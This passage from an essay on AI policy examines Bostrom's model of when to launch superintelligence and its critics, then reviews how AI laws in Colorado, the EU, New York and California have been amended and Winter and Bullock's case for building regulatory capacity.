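Bostrom does not assume that governments could carry out the ideal pause, and he lists many ways an attempt might do harm. Several concern the politics of warning people. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. If the public ignores calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who made the calls. Campaigners might become violent, or AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and marginalising safety researchers.

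Other failures come from stopping only some of the work. Research could move underground, to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, with less public oversight. Countries might cheat on a treaty or accuse one another of cheating. A pause that let progress in chips and algorithms continue could leave an overhang.

A pause could also do harm even if it stopped AI. It might cause a recession, produce rules that add paperwork without making anyone safer, or leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Enforcing it might require a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A short pause might also become a permanent ban.

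For people alive today, a permanent ban would be as final as a failed launch, though they would die over decades instead of all at once. A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water and could keep putting it off. Different people might also make the decision each time. If they are never very old or very sick, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades and leave the decision to a similar group. The basic model doesn't produce endless delay, because its recommended wait depends on the current risk. As long as the risk falls as expected, repeating the calculation a year later gives a wait that is a year shorter.

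The danger depends on who imposes the pause.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, by using up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government | The government lifts its ban, or a developer meets its safety standards | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, or a ban that lasts too long |
| Many countries, by treaty | The countries agree to resume | Cheating, a permanent ban, or an enforcement system that becomes totalitarian |

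Bostrom finds the first kind fairly attractive because it ends by itself. But in his own models the best pause is often longer than a year, and a lead of a few months isn't enough for that. A longer pause would need the cooperation of competitors or governments, just when each has the most to gain by going ahead. Someone would have to prepare for it in advance, which would bring many of the risks he lists. He gives no probabilities for those risks, and acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, such as attracting money to safety research.

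### Problems with the numbers

The basic model overstates how many people die during a short delay. With an average of 40 years of life left and a constant death rate, 2.5 percent of people die each year. In a world of 8.2 billion, that is about 205 million deaths, more than three times the actual 62 million. Real death rates are low for the young and rise with age, so many deaths come later than in the model. If the actual rate of about 0.76 percent stayed constant, the best wait for an initial risk of 50 percent that fell by a tenth each year would be 20 years instead of 9.4. But the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age, so the best wait is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

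The assumption about life extension is also generous. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. Yet in his models the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. A ten-year lag would make little difference in the simplest model, lowering the limit only from 97 to 96 percent. The assumption would matter much more if the treatments never reached most people. The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome, although a successful launch could leave one group in permanent control of everyone else.

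Another problem is how the model measures risk. In a footnote Bostrom defines the risk more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills, so a 20 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. If one person in five died, the survivors could work out what went wrong and have children, whereas a 20 percent chance of extinction might leave nobody alive. The basic model treats extinction as final but gives its finality no weight beyond the number of deaths.

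This reading also makes the 97 percent limit harder to defend. The same arithmetic would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would call that mass murder. A defender can reply that killing most people with certainty is different from letting everyone face the same risk, but the model can't capture that difference because it compares only life expectancy.

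### The people left out

The restriction to people now alive has drawn the most criticism. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom became known partly for impersonal arguments. In 2003 he showed that on such a view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

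In his critique *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself "a kind of deniability clause", which lets him publish a calculation that favours speed and, if anyone calls it reckless, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later, when it may be too late.

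Häggström also argues that people's preferences go well beyond their own wellbeing. He cares about future generations himself, and he expects almost nobody would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and a commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites some evidence against it, a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can reject this gamble without thinking extinction uniquely bad.

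Häggström's objection about consent doesn't depend on that guess. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss whether humanity should be asked. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told another critic that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that someone can analyse the options without settling who ought to choose. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who may decide.

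Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The simplest model does imply this, since a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, more than the 40 expected without the gamble. If an earlier generation had taken such a gamble and lost, nobody alive today would exist, which is not a loss under the model.

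Bostrom concedes much of this. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the analysis leaves out important factors. He told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it might be part of a more plausible view. The paper also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even so, its advice to move quickly towards AGI is easy to repeat without the conditions.

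### Whose deaths count

Bostrom recognises that the best date differs even among people now alive. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them would not survive a long wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would favour a later one, because the young would have more to lose and the old less to gain. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age today mainly because of illness and loneliness.

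Bostrom's basic formula shows how much people can disagree even when they share many assumptions. Everyone in the table below agrees that a failed launch is final, that the risk today is 50 percent, and that research reduces it by a tenth each year. The last two rows add a value for humanity's future, which a failed launch would destroy but a delay would not reduce.

| Whose losses count | Best wait |
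|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 4 months |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 9.4 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 12.7 years |
| People now alive, and a future worth as much as the 1,400 years each of them could gain | 17 years |
| People now alive, and a future worth 100 times as much | 67 years |

These people agree on how correctable AI's mistakes are, how likely they are and how fast research will help, yet they would choose launch dates up to 67 years apart. Counting delay as irreversible too doesn't make reversibility the dividing issue, because they all accept that death is permanent. They disagree about how much weight to give deaths during the wait, compared with the lives that a failed launch would end or prevent.

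If people could undo a failed launch quickly and with little loss, everyone in the table would want to launch at once, just as any owner of the valley would build if undoing the development cost nothing.

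## AI laws that may be hard to repeal

Bostrom fears that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. Dynamists often make a similar complaint about regulation in general, that bad laws stay in force even though companies can withdraw bad products. This view uses the reversibility argument against safeguards, because it treats them as the step that people can't undo. Someone who holds it can consistently support both fast AI development and slow legislation.

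### The option to pass a law later

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills yet. He starts from what lawyers call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. He thinks lawmakers should often let that gap widen, though most people conclude that they should hurry.

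He compares regulators to a firm that can invest now or decide later, a choice that Dixit and Pindyck studied. Regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are, so any estimate of a new rule's value should include the flexibility it preserves or gives up.

He denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and product recalls. He thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks, not rushed state laws. For existential risks, he writes, "detection is more important than prevention".

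The valley example works the same way if the choice is whether to pass a law now, for a small gain, or wait until later experience shows whether it helps or harms. Waiting is better (2 against 1) if the law is permanent, and passing it now is better if legislators can repeal it without difficulty. Rinehart's advice therefore depends on laws being hard to undo, but he never argues that they are.

His argument also depends on the harm being correctable while legislators wait. Detecting a dangerous open model achieves little if thousands of people have already downloaded it.

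### When waiting turns into a ban

A dynamist can use the valley in another way. Suppose a government orders the owner to wait for news, and let *p* be the chance that the order becomes a permanent ban. A permanent ban is worth 0, so waiting is now worth

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2(1 − *p*).

Developing now is still worth 1, so waiting is worse once *p* exceeds one half. Waiting is worth 1.8 if *p* is 10 percent and 0.8 if *p* is 60 percent.

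The limit is lower if people can partly undo the development. If restoring the valley costs 3, developing now is worth 1.5, which is better than waiting when *p* is above 25 percent. The limit also depends on *g*, the chance that the development turns out well. Permanent development is worth 8*g* − 3 and waiting is worth 4*g*(1 − *p*), so developing now is better when *p* is above 3/(4*g*) − 1.

| Chance of good news | Chance of a permanent ban above which waiting loses |
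|---|---|
| 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 7% |

Two people could therefore agree that the development is permanent and that the order has a 50 percent chance of becoming permanent, but disagree about whether to build. Someone who put the chance of good news at 40 percent would wait, while someone who put it at 60 percent would build. If the chance of good news is below 37.5 percent, building is expected to lose money, so the owner should wait even if the order is certain to become a ban.

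Most bad laws end or change eventually. Let *s* be the share of the benefits that people lose before a stuck law is repealed. Waiting is then worth 2(1 − *ps*), and it is the worse choice only if *ps* is greater than one half. If legislators always repeal a bad law before people lose half the benefits, waiting is better even when the law is certain to get stuck for a while. The dynamist's case therefore depends on how long laws last and how much people lose in the meantime.

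### The example of nuclear power

Dynamists' main example of a harmful and lasting mistake is the regulation of nuclear power. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) summarise the case without fully endorsing the dynamist view. They write that overregulation arguably deprived society of the chance to generate cheap and abundant clean energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. If so, the rules did permanent harm that repealing them would not undo.

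It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The features that led Collingridge to call nuclear power inflexible would make plants slow and expensive to build under any rules. Winter and Bullock don't separate the effect of regulation from these other causes.

The nuclear example is also weaker evidence that laws themselves can't change. In 2024, 45 years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the licensing of reactors, so American nuclear law looks very slow to correct but not impossible. Germany has changed its law more readily. It passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002, gave its reactors extra years in 2010, withdrew most of those years in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed its last three reactors in 2023. The German parliament could repeal the phase-out quickly, but the country would then need many years to build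 new plants and train people to run them.

AI may differ on this last point. An AI company that had to stop training could keep its chips and resume within months if the law changed, though that would be too late for patients who had died waiting for a treatment.

### How quickly AI laws have changed

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. The law was meant to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it. They failed to agree in their 2025 regular session, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that a special session that summer could agree only on a delay. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that the delay moved the law's effective date from February 1 to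 June 30, 2026.

The AI company xAI then sued, and Colorado's attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce the law. On May 1, 2026, legislators introduced a replacement. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is much narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the requirements for companies to run risk management programmes and assess a system's likely impact. Companies must still tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can correct false data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. These rules start on January 1, 2027. The original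 act never took effect, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Amendments postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until December 2027, and systems inside products have until August 2028. The Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025, so the change took about eight months. The original Act took just over three years from proposal to final approval, according to the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

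The EU also tightened the Act. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* describes a new ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate nude images of real people or sexual images of children. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, did not change, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

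New York moved fastest, amending its RAISE Act 14 weeks after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. The act makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and set enforcement to begin in January 2027. They kept the core duties to publish information.

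California's SB 53, a similar law, has been in force since January 2026. Legislators did much of the loosening before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department can now recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. That makes the law harder to correct if it turns out too strict or too weak.

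In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, one of which requires a public registry of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That month he also ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

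| Law | Final approval | What legislators changed | Time from approval to change | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Postponed it, then replaced it | 15 months, then 2 years | January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | May 2024 | Postponed them and narrowed some | 26 months | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Narrowed it and cut the fines | 14 weeks | January 2027 |
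| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Narrowed it before passage | None | January 2026 |

None of the amendments gave a law an end date, but Colorado set one for a concession to companies. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. That requirement then expires automatically, which makes the law stricter.

Legislators can change AI laws within months once they agree. But this is weak evidence against the dynamists, because in Colorado, New York and the EU legislators made their changes before the main rules applied. Few companies had built their business around the rules, and few officials had jobs that depended on them. A law that has been in force for 20 years may have many more defenders, including established companies that can afford to comply when newcomers can't. SB 53 is the only one of the four laws that companies have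 had to comply with, and only for 11 months.

An advocate of caution could say that the record shows the opposite of the dynamists' slogan. Colorado repealed its safeguards 13 days after legislators introduced the repeal bill, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

Changing a law often burdens those who have to follow it. Companies in Colorado have had to prepare for three different starting dates. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 more months, because the attorney general's final rules would appear only shortly before the January deadline. In his draft, the attorney general kept the deadline but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a promise doesn't bind anyone and gives businesses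 nothing to plan around. Postrel would have some sympathy with this objection, since she wants rules to be lasting and credible, so a dynamist can't simply ask for laws that are as easy to change as possible.

Federal laws are probably harder to change than state ones. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. This is a problem for Rinehart's proposal to leave speculative risks to the federal government, because a mistaken rule would be hardest to repeal there. It is also a problem for other opponents of regulation, because a law against regulating can be just as hard to repeal as a regulation. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass rules of its own.

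### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid overregulating AI for now but spend heavily on becoming able to regulate it well. They call this radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
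2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large military and civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption separates them from Rinehart. Suppose a competent agency takes three years to build, and a dangerous model will appear four years from now, with six months' warning. A government that starts building the agency now will have it ready a year before the model appears, while one that waits for the warning will have it ready two and a half years after.

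They also expect governments to learn little by waiting unless they pay for better information. In the valley example, waiting was worth 2*q*, where *q* was the chance that it would bring news. If paying for better information raises a legislature's chance of learning what it needs from 40 to 80 percent, the value of waiting rises from 0.8 to 1.6. Passing a permanent law now is worth 1, so the legislature should pass it if the chance is 40 percent and wait if it is 80 percent.

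Winter and Bullock return to the nuclear example to argue against leaving AI to the market. Many people now think governments regulated nuclear power too strictly, but almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be as important as those of nuclear technology, and conclude that governments will regulate it anyway. A government that has not prepared is likely to respond late and harshly, and may harm the industry without protecting anyone.

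Much like Sunstein, they object that strict precaution ignores the harm a rule can do. They accept that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh very large benefits, but don't think this settles what to do. Authoritarian states would probably continue the research, and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that officials can predict technology well enough to regulate it in advance. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

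Their proposals include public reporting by AI companies, confidential reports to governments, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They think these would hardly slow innovation. For example, one reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They would have governments spend almost without limit because, if the stakes are as high as they assume, even a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping would be worth its price.

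They also want rules that regulators can update. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but legislators would have had to pass a new bill.

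### Objections from both sides

A dynamist may fear that a government with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only gather information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They admit they can't rule out abuse. They propose no large expansion of emergency powers, because they think the US government already appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute.

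Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, give this fear a formal basis. In their model, a regulator cares more about consumers than about companies' profits, and so tends to be too cautious. If the expected harm from a product is small, society does best to limit the regulator's budget, since she would otherwise investigate too much. If the expected harm is large, she should have enough money to investigate and the power to ban the product without proof. Winter and Bullock's advice to spend almost without limit fits the second case. A dynamist who expects little harm from AI could accept Winter and Bullock's account of how long agencies take to build and still want a small agency.

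Flexible rules also leave voters with less control. An agency can act faster if it doesn't have to consult the public, but people then lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against public control. California's legislators chose a different balance, keeping the power over SB 53's definitions for themselves.

Advocates of caution complain instead that an option is useful only if someone can exercise it in time. Suppose government testers discover that a company is about to build a system that nobody could control. The testers can tell Congress, but Congress rarely passes anything, as Winter and Bullock themselves say. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a model reaches a set level of danger, which would help if legislators passed them beforehand. So would the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model. Neither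 would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that anyone would recognise the last safe moment.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) shows that a middle course also requires evidence that can distinguish safe uses of a technology from dangerous ones. In its model, a regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. She should block it if the first loss is much smaller, allow it if the first is much larger, and otherwise wait and monitor. If people don't trust the evidence at all, waiting is never the best choice, and each group demands a ban or a release according to its own view of the losses. More government testing would then do little to bring the two sides together.

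If the reversibility claim is right, a policy that keeps options open should appeal to both camps, and to some extent this one does. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) presents it as a third way between regulating and not regulating. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, interviewed Bullock about it on its podcast, though an interview isn't an endorsement. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to hire more AI experts. Toner and both groups of forecasters want more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers.

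Measures that require companies to do more have less support. Winter and Bullock consider audits only a fairly small burden. Even so, Xinhua reported that a software trade association opposed the auditing laws California passed in September 2026, although OpenAI supported them. The association objected to separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still developing.

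People who agree on this package may still disagree about pace, since the package barely changes it. Winter and Bullock invite people who want a ban to support their measures while continuing to campaign for one. Suppose a new testing agency reported a 1 in 50 chance that the next model would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Someone who had supported the agency to stop dangerous models would ask the government to use its option to intervene, while someone who had supported it to avoid premature laws might ask for more tests.
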